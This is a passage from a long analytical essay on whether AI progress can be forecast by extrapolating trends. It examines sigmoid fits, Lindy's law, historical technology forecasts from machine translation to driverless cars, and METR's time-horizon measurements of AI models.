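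Real processes can be harder to project than this. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then start to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would give no information about the ceiling. The paper also simulates two epidemics with quite different levels of immunity and incubation periods. Their case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

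Sandberg and colleagues found that sigmoids fitted to early data are biased and tend to put the bend close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have kept predicting an imminent peak since then, but production has kept rising. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper used a sigmoid model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote about it the following year, the count was at least ten times as high.

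They recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the bend as a lower bound, at least where growth slows gradually as the level rises. Their main remedy is to learn about the process itself. In one experiment, they drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from them, 500 times over. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. (Any single estimate was much less reliable than these averages.)

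None of this shows that AI's ceiling is far away. If early data can't reveal a nearby ceiling, they can't rule one out either, since an exponential curve would fit them well whether the ceiling is near or far. Until growth starts to slow, the data can give almost no reason to favor "levels off in three years" over "levels off in thirty" or the reverse (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

### Three bends called too early

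The blogger Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects cases where forecasters wrongly predicted that a trend was about to slow. In one case, he writes, UN forecasters kept projecting that the fall in birth rates was about to slow, but rates in many countries kept falling at a steady pace. He accepts that the fall has to slow eventually and may have done so in South Korea last year.

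Alexander's second example is solar power. He describes yearly projections, labelled WEO, in which new installations level off almost immediately, while actual installations kept growing. He attributes the projections to a "World Energy Organization", but the initials almost certainly stand for the *World Energy Outlook*, the yearly report of the International Energy Agency. Farmer and Lafond describe a similar gap in a different scenario from the same agency. In that scenario, which was meant to be favourable to renewables, solar panels generated 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. When they simply extended the growth of solar energy, it reached 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. But a scenario is not quite a forecast, and Farmer and Lafond didn't present their own extrapolation as reliable. They warn that production seems more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend.

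The research organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and its researchers had concluded that this length was growing exponentially. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to the same series in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* Their fit put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. According to Alexander, the next model released departed from their curve.

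The original paper is more cautious than Alexander's account of it. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and write that they don't aim to give a rigorous forecast of their own. They wanted to show that the exponential forecast was fragile. But they write in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, so Alexander's criticism isn't unfair. The bend in their fitted curve falls just before the end of the data, where Sandberg and colleagues would expect it to fall if the curve were fitted too early.

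The paper also presents a second model, in which AI's ability is the product of two sigmoids. One represents the basic language model and the other the ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train for in 2024. In a product of several sigmoids, each component adds to the overall growth rate during its early phase and stops adding to it once it levels off. Growth therefore continues until the last component levels off, and the curve can look exponential for a long time even though no single component keeps growing. In this model, the reasoning curve was due to bend in June 2026, and the forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July.

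Both sides can accept this picture. Extrapolators can say that a new technology has always arrived when an old one stopped improving, and sceptics can say that nothing guarantees the next one. Ge and colleagues conclude that forecasting AI depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which curve-fitting can't determine.

### Lindy's law

Alexander proposes that people who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This rule of thumb is known as Lindy's law.

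Let a trend last D years in total, and suppose that someone comes across it at a random moment, T years after it began. "Random" means that the fraction of its life that is over, u = T/D, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if D is at least T + t. Since D = T/u, this happens whenever u is no more than T/(T + t). A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 has a chance of exactly T/(T + t) of falling in that range, so:

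P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). That chance is 25% at t = T/3 and 50% at t = T, which is the rule of thumb that a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has.

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula then gives a median of seven more years and a 2/9 (22%) chance that the era will end within two. Alexander calls this median the average, but the average is infinite because the formula assigns so much probability to extremely long durations.

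In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander uses the same rule to answer people who think AGI needs a fundamentally new method. The transformer is nine years old. If there has been no breakthrough as big since then, the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for the next one and a 25% chance that it comes within three. Modern deep learning is 16 years old by his count, so a breakthrough of that size has a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance of coming within a little over five. Alexander concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should take the possibility of AGI within three to five years seriously.

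The 25% doesn't establish that conclusion, because the next breakthrough as big as the transformer might not be the one that AGI needs. If there is a 50% chance that it is, the 25% falls to 12.5%, and developers would still have to turn the idea into a working system. Alexander addresses this last step by noting that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the computing power is now in place. He doesn't address the chance that the breakthrough is the wrong one.

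### Objections to the law

The result depends heavily on when one starts counting. Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to today's language models, and most of them would be a defensible starting point for "the current trend". With 2019 added, the formula gives the following for 2026:

| Starting point | Age in years | Median further years | Chance of ending within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
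| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| The "scaling era" (2019) | 7 | 7 | 22% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 | 18% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 | 11% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 59 | 3% |

Choosing between these rows requires deciding which discovery is causing the present improvement, a causal judgement that the law was supposed to make unnecessary.

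A deeper objection is that nobody has shown that the lifetimes of technological trends follow a Pareto distribution, as Lindy's law assumes. Applied to a healthy 90-year-old, the law gives an even chance of living to 180. It fails because we know roughly how long humans live, so we know that most of a 90-year-old's life is over. It also fails for radioactive atoms, because an old atom is exactly as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one. Lindy's law is right for things whose lifetimes could be on any scale, from weeks to centuries, when their age is the only clue to that scale. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution but says he doesn't know what this even means for AI.

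Farmer and Lafond's data can't settle whether Lindy's law holds, because their records often stop for reasons unrelated to the technology. Many of the chemical series, for example, end around 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published the book they come from. A proper test would need a large set of trends with known beginnings and ends, chosen without regard to how long they lasted.

Sandberg and colleagues discuss the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's "Copernican" rule, which is closely related to the law, and advise caution in using it to estimate when a trend will bend. They also point out that it shouldn't be used to estimate the height of a sigmoid. A process that follows a sigmoid spends most of its time near the bottom or top, so someone observing it at a random time is unlikely to find it halfway up.

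People also notice trends once they have become conspicuous, not at random times, and AI attracts far more attention in 2026 than it did in 2017. If people typically notice a trend only in the last quarter of its life, a nine-year-old trend has at most three years left, with a median of about 1.3. If they notice trends early, the law is too pessimistic. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI, but in either case the even chance that the derivation relies on no longer holds.

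Alexander's examples are also selective. They include only forecasters who expected a trend to bend too early, and it would be easy to list forecasters who made the opposite mistake. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, and the population grew by about 2% a year over the next decade, after centuries in which growth had mostly been speeding up. Under Lindy's law, the acceleration would have had an even chance of lasting for centuries more. Instead, the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and the population is now a little over 8 billion, rather than the 11 billion it would have reached at the 1960s rate.

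### Whether a forecast needs a cause

Many sceptics therefore want anyone who claims that a trend will continue to explain what drives it and why that will still be there in ten years. Alexander agrees that this is the best way to forecast when it can be done. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast an epidemic much better than someone with only a curve. For AI, he thinks forecasters understand some of the causes, such as how companies build data centres and what these cost. Other causes are poorly understood, including why more computing power improves models so regularly.

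Requiring an explanation for every forecast is too strict. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies without knowing why any of them was getting cheaper. They hope that causal theories will eventually do better, but a bad explanation can be worse than none. They point out that experts who supposedly understood nuclear power underestimated its cost in the US by a factor of about three for decades.

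Defenders of Lindy's law can add that people have to make plans before the science is finished, and that someone who refuses to use any default usually has one anyway. A person who dismisses a trend because it will level off "at some point", and then plans as if it were levelling off now, has made a forecast without defending it. Alexander argues that sceptics who have a model of AI progress should say what it is and where other people's models go wrong, while those who treat AI as a black box should explain why they don't expect what Lindy's law predicts.

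That's a fair challenge to anyone who is sure that AI will soon stall, but it is much weaker support for confidence that it won't. The trends in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues project have run for about a decade and would have to run for another, which has an even chance under Lindy's law. This figure already includes the possibility that the money runs out, so it covers the second premise as well as the fourth. If the third premise has an 80% chance of holding, the argument as a whole has a 40% chance, down from the 51% that three separate guesses of 80% gave. This assumes that ten more years would be enough.

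The default is also extremely vague. For a nine-year-old trend, the middle 95% of the probability runs from about another 12 weeks to another 351 years. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about AI, but people who follow it closely know a fair amount, and almost any knowledge of chips, electricity, data or budgets should outweigh the default.

Alexander thinks the real odds are better than the law suggests. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have, and then progress to resume. He also expects the much larger number of AI researchers to make up for the easy discoveries being gone. He may be right, but his own list includes a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. More money and more people probably make a repeat of that less likely, but "a few months" is still not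 a safe estimate.

### From a measured quantity to a new ability

Everything Farmer and Lafond forecast had a unit. A projection of solar prices is in dollars per watt throughout, so anyone can check it later, and past errors show how wide the error bars should be. Even then, they had trouble finding units that keep their meaning over time. A television set from 1990 is a much better product than one from 1950, but a series of prices misses that.

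AI researchers have to construct their units of measurement. METR's series gives task lengths in minutes and hours, which look like physical measurements, but each value is a statistical estimate that depends on a particular set of 228 tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They don't dispute that the series has grown exponentially, but they find that equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally hard. For AI, the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

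A projection of this series can support the claim that AI systems will complete software tasks of a certain length by a certain year. It would have wide error bars and might be wrong, but it would be the same type of forecast as the one for solar panels. "AI will run a major company better than any executive" is a different type of claim, because that ability isn't a value on the METR scale or on any other scale that people have measured over time. There is no record from which to estimate a drift or the size of the shocks, so Farmer and Lafond's formula can't be applied.

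Predicting a new ability from a trend requires evidence about which value of the measured quantity corresponds to that ability. The graphs at the start of Alexander's essay have a horizontal line marked "High", and the dispute over sigmoids is about whether the curve will reach it. Even a perfect forecast of the curve would not establish how high the line should be.

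## Five technologies whose future was projected from early gains

People have often predicted large advances from early technical gains, and some of those predictions have had decades to come true or fail. Machine translation, computer chips, fusion power, genome sequencing and driverless cars all improved quickly at some stage. Each time, well-informed people predicted much bigger advances and governments or investors paid for the attempt, but only the chip forecast stayed close to schedule.

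### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. The system, which IBM had built with Georgetown University, had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and only six rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The stem *ugl-*, for instance, could mean "angle" or "coal", and the program chose between them by checking which ending came next. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in five years, perhaps three, computers might well be translating several languages in important fields.

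The system did well partly because its designers had also chosen the sentences. None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But the sentences on other topics impressed journalists most, and Hutchins finds that the designers had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences. When Georgetown set up a full research project in 1956, with CIA money, its staff studied the 1954 method for a few months and then abandoned it.

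Bar-Hillel, whose term "first-step fallacy" came up earlier, worked in machine translation as the field grew. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimates that worldwide spending on it rose from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958. Many researchers believed they would soon have a working system. He thought they were misled by how quickly they had solved many problems, because those were the easy ones.

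Bar-Hillel also thought that researchers were misjudging how much work was left. Suppose that a 20-word Russian sentence has 20,000 possible English renderings, and a program cuts these to 81 by settling every word except four, which still have three possible meanings each (3⁴ = 81). The program has eliminated 99.6% of the renderings. But picking one rendering out of 20,000 takes about 14.3 yes-or-no decisions, and picking one out of 81 still takes 6.3, so by this measure the program has done only a little over half the work. The remaining decisions are also the hardest. In an appendix to *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) calls this mistake the "80% fallacy". He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain out of reach forever.

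His main argument in the appendix uses a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. The text doesn't give the sizes of these objects, so a program can't learn them by examining more of it. The program needs knowledge about the world. When colleagues suggested supplying that knowledge to the machine, Bar-Hillel replied that this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. He concluded that no "existing or imaginable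 program" could determine what "pen" meant.

Six years later, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, came to a similar practical conclusion. Its report *Language and Machines* (1966) found that nobody had produced useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing and that none was "in immediate prospect". In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people reading human translations. The committee also printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration alongside the output of four newer systems, and the older sentences were easier to read.

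Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, criticises this comparison because the newer systems had to deal with unprepared text, while the old one only had to handle a fixed set of sentences. The criticism is fair, but the same difference made the 1954 demonstration poor evidence about general translation. The committee estimated that the government had spent $20 million over ten years, though Hutchins thinks spending on actual translation research was nearer $12–13 million. The committee's report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years.

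The methods that eventually worked were very different. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers began using large collections of translated text to estimate which English words were likely to correspond to which foreign ones. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, dates the turning point to the 1990s, when large bodies of text became available. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. A year later, Google researchers introduced the transformer, and translation was its first main test. Machine translation, which the US government had largely given up on, therefore helped produce the language models whose future is now in dispute.

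The best evidence of success comes from WMT, a yearly competition in which professional annotators mark errors in the output of translation systems and in a human translation of the same text. Kim, Park and Kim report in *REBEAL* (2026) that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the segments in the human translations, depending on the language pair, so a system that beats them may still fall short of the best translators. The organisers of WMT (2025) describe general translation between major languages as nearly human in quality, but consider specialised texts, such as legal and financial ones, far from solved. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, denies that translation is solved and says that it constantly fails in real conversations. He offers no data,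 and the WMT results make his view hard to accept for ordinary written text.

### What became of Bar-Hillel's warning

Bar-Hillel (1962) reported the view that machine translation had reached an impasse and would need "a radical change in the whole approach". That is roughly what happened. But he had also claimed, wrongly, that fully automatic high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". By high quality he meant the standard of an average qualified translator, which machines now seem to reach on general text in major languages. Current language models also handle his example of the box in the pen, although it is so famous that their training data probably included both the example and its explanation.

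Bar-Hillel's mistake was to conclude that because nobody could write all this knowledge down for a machine, no machine could have it. This is the first-step fallacy in reverse, since it treats the failure of one method as proof that there is no other. Neural networks picked up enough of the knowledge from text, without anyone listing the facts. Bar-Hillel came close to seeing this alternative in the main paper, where he doubted that machines would ever translate well consistently unless they could learn. But he also warned there against overestimating what statistics could contribute, and statistics gathered from text turned out to be essential.

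Even so, a funder who took Bar-Hillel's advice in 1960 and invested in tools for human translators would have been right for decades. One who believed Dostert in 1954 would have expected useful systems by 1959. Victor Yngve, who led the translation group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave what now looks like the best forecast. He told ALPAC he was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon the necessary knowledge would come.

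Bar-Hillel also correctly warned of a danger that has grown as machine translation has improved. He argued that smooth output with occasional errors is more dangerous than visibly rough output, because the reader gets no warning. WMT (2025) describes the same problem in modern systems on its page about special tests for such errors, where it notes that a seriously misleading sentence can be fluent and appear among others that seem perfect.

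### Transistor density

In 1965 Gordon Moore had only a few years of data. The most economical chips held about 60 components, and the number had been doubling every year. He projected 65,000 components by 1975 and wrote that such chips would lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. In 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

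The slower forecast held up well. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has 80 billion. That is about 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. Part of the increase came from making chips bigger. The 4004 measured 12 square millimetres and the H100 measures 814, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. Even so, density grew about 500,000-fold, and the products Moore imagined all arrived.

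Investing in chips was less risky than investing in the other cases. Customers could use a denser chip as soon as it went on sale, so each generation helped pay for the next, though the research effort needed to keep the doubling going rose enormously. Engineers usually knew which obstacles lay one or two generations ahead, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that marked the problems with no known solution. Solving these required inventions, including three-dimensional transistors and machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. But manufacturers could introduce the inventions one at a time while continuing to etch transistors into silicon.

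The projection for transistor counts failed when people extended it to processor speed. For decades, smaller transistors had also switched faster at the same power density, so speeds rose along with transistor counts. Around 2000, Intel expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade. Heat and leaking current stopped the rise in the mid-2000s at around 3 to 4 gigahertz, while transistor counts kept growing. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which speeds up only work that programmers can divide among them.

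### Nuclear fusion

A fusion reactor has to keep its fuel hot enough, dense enough and well enough insulated for the reaction to sustain itself. Physicists combine these requirements in the "triple product" of density, temperature and confinement time. For the usual fuel, an equal mixture of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium, the reaction must heat the fuel at least as fast as heat escapes:

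(n²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × E ≥ 3nT/τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily they fuse, and E is the part of each reaction's energy that stays in the fuel. T is the temperature in units of energy, and τ is the confinement time, which measures how long the fuel holds its heat. Rearranging gives:

nTτ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

Between about 100 and 200 million °C, ⟨σv⟩ grows roughly in proportion to T², so the right side stays nearly constant at about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Fusion researchers, unlike AI researchers, therefore know what value they have to reach.

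Between the Soviet T-3 machine of the late 1960s and Japan's JT-60U in the 1990s, fusion's triple product rose roughly ten-thousandfold, doubling about every two years like the transistor count. In 1955, before these gains, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the turn of the century.

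In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. After that, performance nearly stopped improving in machines of this kind, which hold the fuel with magnets. Much better performance required a far larger machine, because heat takes longer to escape from a larger volume. That machine is ITER, which seven partners, including the European Union, the US and China, agreed in 2006 to build. It was originally planned to start in 2016, but under the 2024 schedule research will begin in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Its costs have grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion.

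Part of the delay came from a lack of money. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration plant by about 1990 at its most generous funding level and gave no date at its lowest. Actual spending ended up below the lowest level, so the fusion forecasts failed partly because the second premise, continued investment, did not hold. But the triple product also omits several requirements. A power plant's walls must survive years of neutron bombardment, and the plant must breed its own tritium and sell its electricity at a competitive price.

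The National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers instead of holding it with magnets, shows how large this gap is. In December 2022 it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a result researchers had sought for decades, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. A shot in 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules, still only about 3% of the electricity used. As of 2026, no fusion plant has supplied power to a grid. Private companies have raised billions of dollars, and one of the largest, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, planned at the start of 2026 to switch on its test machine in 2027. The company's more powerful magnets may allow reactors much smaller than ITER, but nobody has run such a reactor yet.

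### The Human Genome Project

deBoer compares AI to the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read a complete set of human DNA. He writes that the smartest people in the world were convinced it would change human life forever, and that its consequences were "notoriously underwhelming". His essay contains no figures on sequencing or medicine, so the comparison needs checking against the record.

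The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and finished in 2003. When President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the US public effort, expected a complete transformation of therapeutic medicine in perhaps 15 or 20 years.

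Sequencing technology then improved far more than most people expected. The US genome institute puts the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a fall by a factor of about 180,000. If the cost had halved every two years over those 21 years, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1,400.

Medicine changed much more slowly. By 2020, the end of Collins's range, doctors still treated most common diseases without looking at a patient's genome. One reason is that common traits are usually influenced by many genetic variants, most with a tiny effect. A 2022 study of more than five million people linked about 12,000 points in the genome to height alone. Knowing such variants doesn't reveal which protein a drug should target. When researchers have a good target, they still need to find a safe drug and test it on patients for years, and cheap sequencing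 does little to shorten that process.

But deBoer's word for what happened to the promise, "poof", is too strong. A blood test that reads fragments of fetal DNA has replaced many riskier prenatal procedures since 2011. Oncologists routinely choose some cancer drugs by sequencing the tumour, and many families with rare diseases now get a diagnosis. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. It disables a genetic switch that researchers found by comparing many people's genomes. The treatment costs about $2.2 million per patient in the US, so it hasn't transformed most people's healthcare, but it can be close to a cure for the patients who receive it.

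deBoer's own yardstick is also more generous than his verdict. He says that the car had utterly changed the American landscape within a quarter of a century of becoming a mass product. The same allowance for the genome, counted from 2003, runs until 2028. Medicine will probably still fall well short of Clinton's promise by then, so deBoer is right about the timetable and right that experts can be collectively overconfident.

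The price of AI work could collapse without a matching rise in ability, just as the price of genome sequencing collapsed without a matching rise in cures. The analogy is weaker for AI products, because a DNA sequence is information that somebody else must turn into a treatment, whereas an AI system that fixes a bug has done the job the customer wanted. The genome is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI will soon end disease than to doubt that it will soon do most office work.

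### Driverless cars

In March 2004 the US military research agency DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless car crossed about 140 miles of desert fastest. The best car travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google started its own project in 2009, and by 2015 many people in the industry were predicting when driverless cars would be ready. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. Elon Musk said Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy. In 2016 Ford promised that by 2021 it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels for use in taxi services.

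The test data made such dates look reasonable. On California roads in 2015, Google's cars drove an average of 1,244 miles between "disengagements", when the human driver had to take over. In 2016, the year Google renamed the project Waymo, the average was 5,128, about four times as far. American drivers go roughly 500,000 miles between crashes reported to the police. If Waymo's average had kept quadrupling every year, it would have reached that number in early 2020. But the 2017 average was 5,596, a gain of only 9%. Comparing disengagements with crashes was also dubious, because a disengagement isn't a crash and the companies chose where to test.

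All these dates passed. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after one had dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026, when it raised $16 billion, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, mostly in China. In a peer-reviewed paper, Waymo's own staff found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Both services are real businesses, but they are still small. Uber handles about 38 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide, so it matches Waymo's weekly total in about 15 minutes. Waymo's cars also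 drive only in areas the company has mapped, and remote staff advise the software in unclear situations.

The delay came mostly from rare situations. Engineers mastered ordinary driving early, and it makes up nearly all the miles, but a driverless car also has to cope with a police officer's hand signals or a mattress on the motorway. Nobody had a full list of such events, so nobody could tell how many were left. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets until the company suspended the service. A single dark traffic light is easy to prepare for, but hundreds failed at once and too many cars requested remote help. Driverless cars may be the best example of the 80% fallacy, which Bar-Hillel described when writing about Russian words with several possible translations.

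### What separates the chips from the rest

| Case | Was the measured quantity the promised good? | Were the remaining obstacles known? | Did it take a change of method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | No: chosen sentences, not ordinary text | The main one was, but not how to overcome it | Yes, to statistics and then neural networks |
| Transistor density | Nearly | Mostly, a generation or two ahead | Yes, but in small steps |
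| Fusion | No: necessary for a power plant but not enough | Largely | Unclear |
| Human genome | No: cheap sequences, not cures | Mostly not | Yes, for treatments such as gene editing |
| Driverless cars | No: miles between interventions, not driving anywhere | No, because rare events have no full list | Partly, with more learning and fewer hand-written rules |

Chips are the only case in which the measured quantity was nearly what people wanted. Moore forecast more components per chip, and buyers wanted that too. In the other four cases, forecasters had to assume that gains on the measure would lead to a different result, and most of the delay came in getting from one to the other. In this respect, AI looks more like those four late cases if the promise is superintelligence, and more like chips if the promise is only cheaper or better versions of today's products.

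Knowing the obstacles helped forecasters less than one might expect. Fusion researchers knew by the 1990s that they needed a bigger machine, and three decades later they are still building it. Bar-Hillel precisely identified the main obstacle to machine translation, but this made him too confident that it would last forever. Forecasts for driverless cars suffered most from ignorance of the obstacles, because forecasters assumed that a short list of known problems was complete. The lists of problems that researchers now say stand between language models and AGI could also be incomplete. Or they could be too long, if a single advance solves several problems at once, as learning from text did for translation.

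A trend can't be used to predict when a technology will reach a goal if reaching it requires replacing the whole method. In machine translation, progress with hand-written rules during the 1950s gave no indication of when statistical methods would arrive or how well they would work. Chip makers, by contrast, replaced their techniques a piece at a time, and the trend continued through each replacement. Today's product gains would not indicate when AGI will arrive if AGI needed a change comparable to the one in translation.

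The delays are much weaker evidence that the distant goal will never come. Machines now translate, some cars drive themselves, and gene editing treats sickle-cell disease. Even fusion researchers have got more energy out of their fuel than their lasers put in. The optimists were most often wrong about the date, by a few years for driverless cars and by about half a century for translation.

These five cases were hand-picked, so they yield no base rate, and one success among them doesn't give today's AI forecasts a 20% chance. Moore's law is famous because it held, and deBoer picked the genome because it disappointed him. Another author could have made extrapolation look safe by choosing mobile phones, solar panels and the Moon landings, or foolish by choosing supersonic airliners and nuclear-powered cars. To estimate how often such projections succeed, someone would have to collect them as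 people made them, including the ones everybody has forgotten, and decide in advance what counts as success and by when. The five cases also can't show which of the three features matters most, since chips differ from the others in several ways at once.

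## What measurements of AI capability show and leave out

The most widely used numbers for projecting improvement in AI products are METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs an AI system on each task six times, checks for cheating and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so it can be written as

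p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong forum posts. Those two points give a b of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of just under 4 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about half a minute.

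A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

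### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a week later, and Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives METR's estimate for it. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

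| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
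| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | about 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 90-fold, or six and a half doublings in 32 months. It grew substantially on any reasonable reading of the intervals, but the rate is much less certain. METR's doubling time is 196.5 days if the trend starts in 2019, 130.8 days if it starts in 2023 and 88.6 days if it starts in 2024. Two years after Opus 4.5, these rates would give horizons of about 70, 255 and 1,600 hours, which range from less than two weeks of full-time work to about 40 weeks.

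Changing the set of tasks also made progress look faster, because GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two sets don't measure quite the same thing.

Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian describe. Difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement can move a model across that whole range. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still near the lower end. But the uneven scale can't explain all of the acceleration, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range, and the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months between it and Opus 4.5.

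In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, involving regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values in a statistical fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The January figures in the table predate the correction. On METR's fastest trend, a 20% cut amounts to about a month of progress, so it hardly changes the overall picture.

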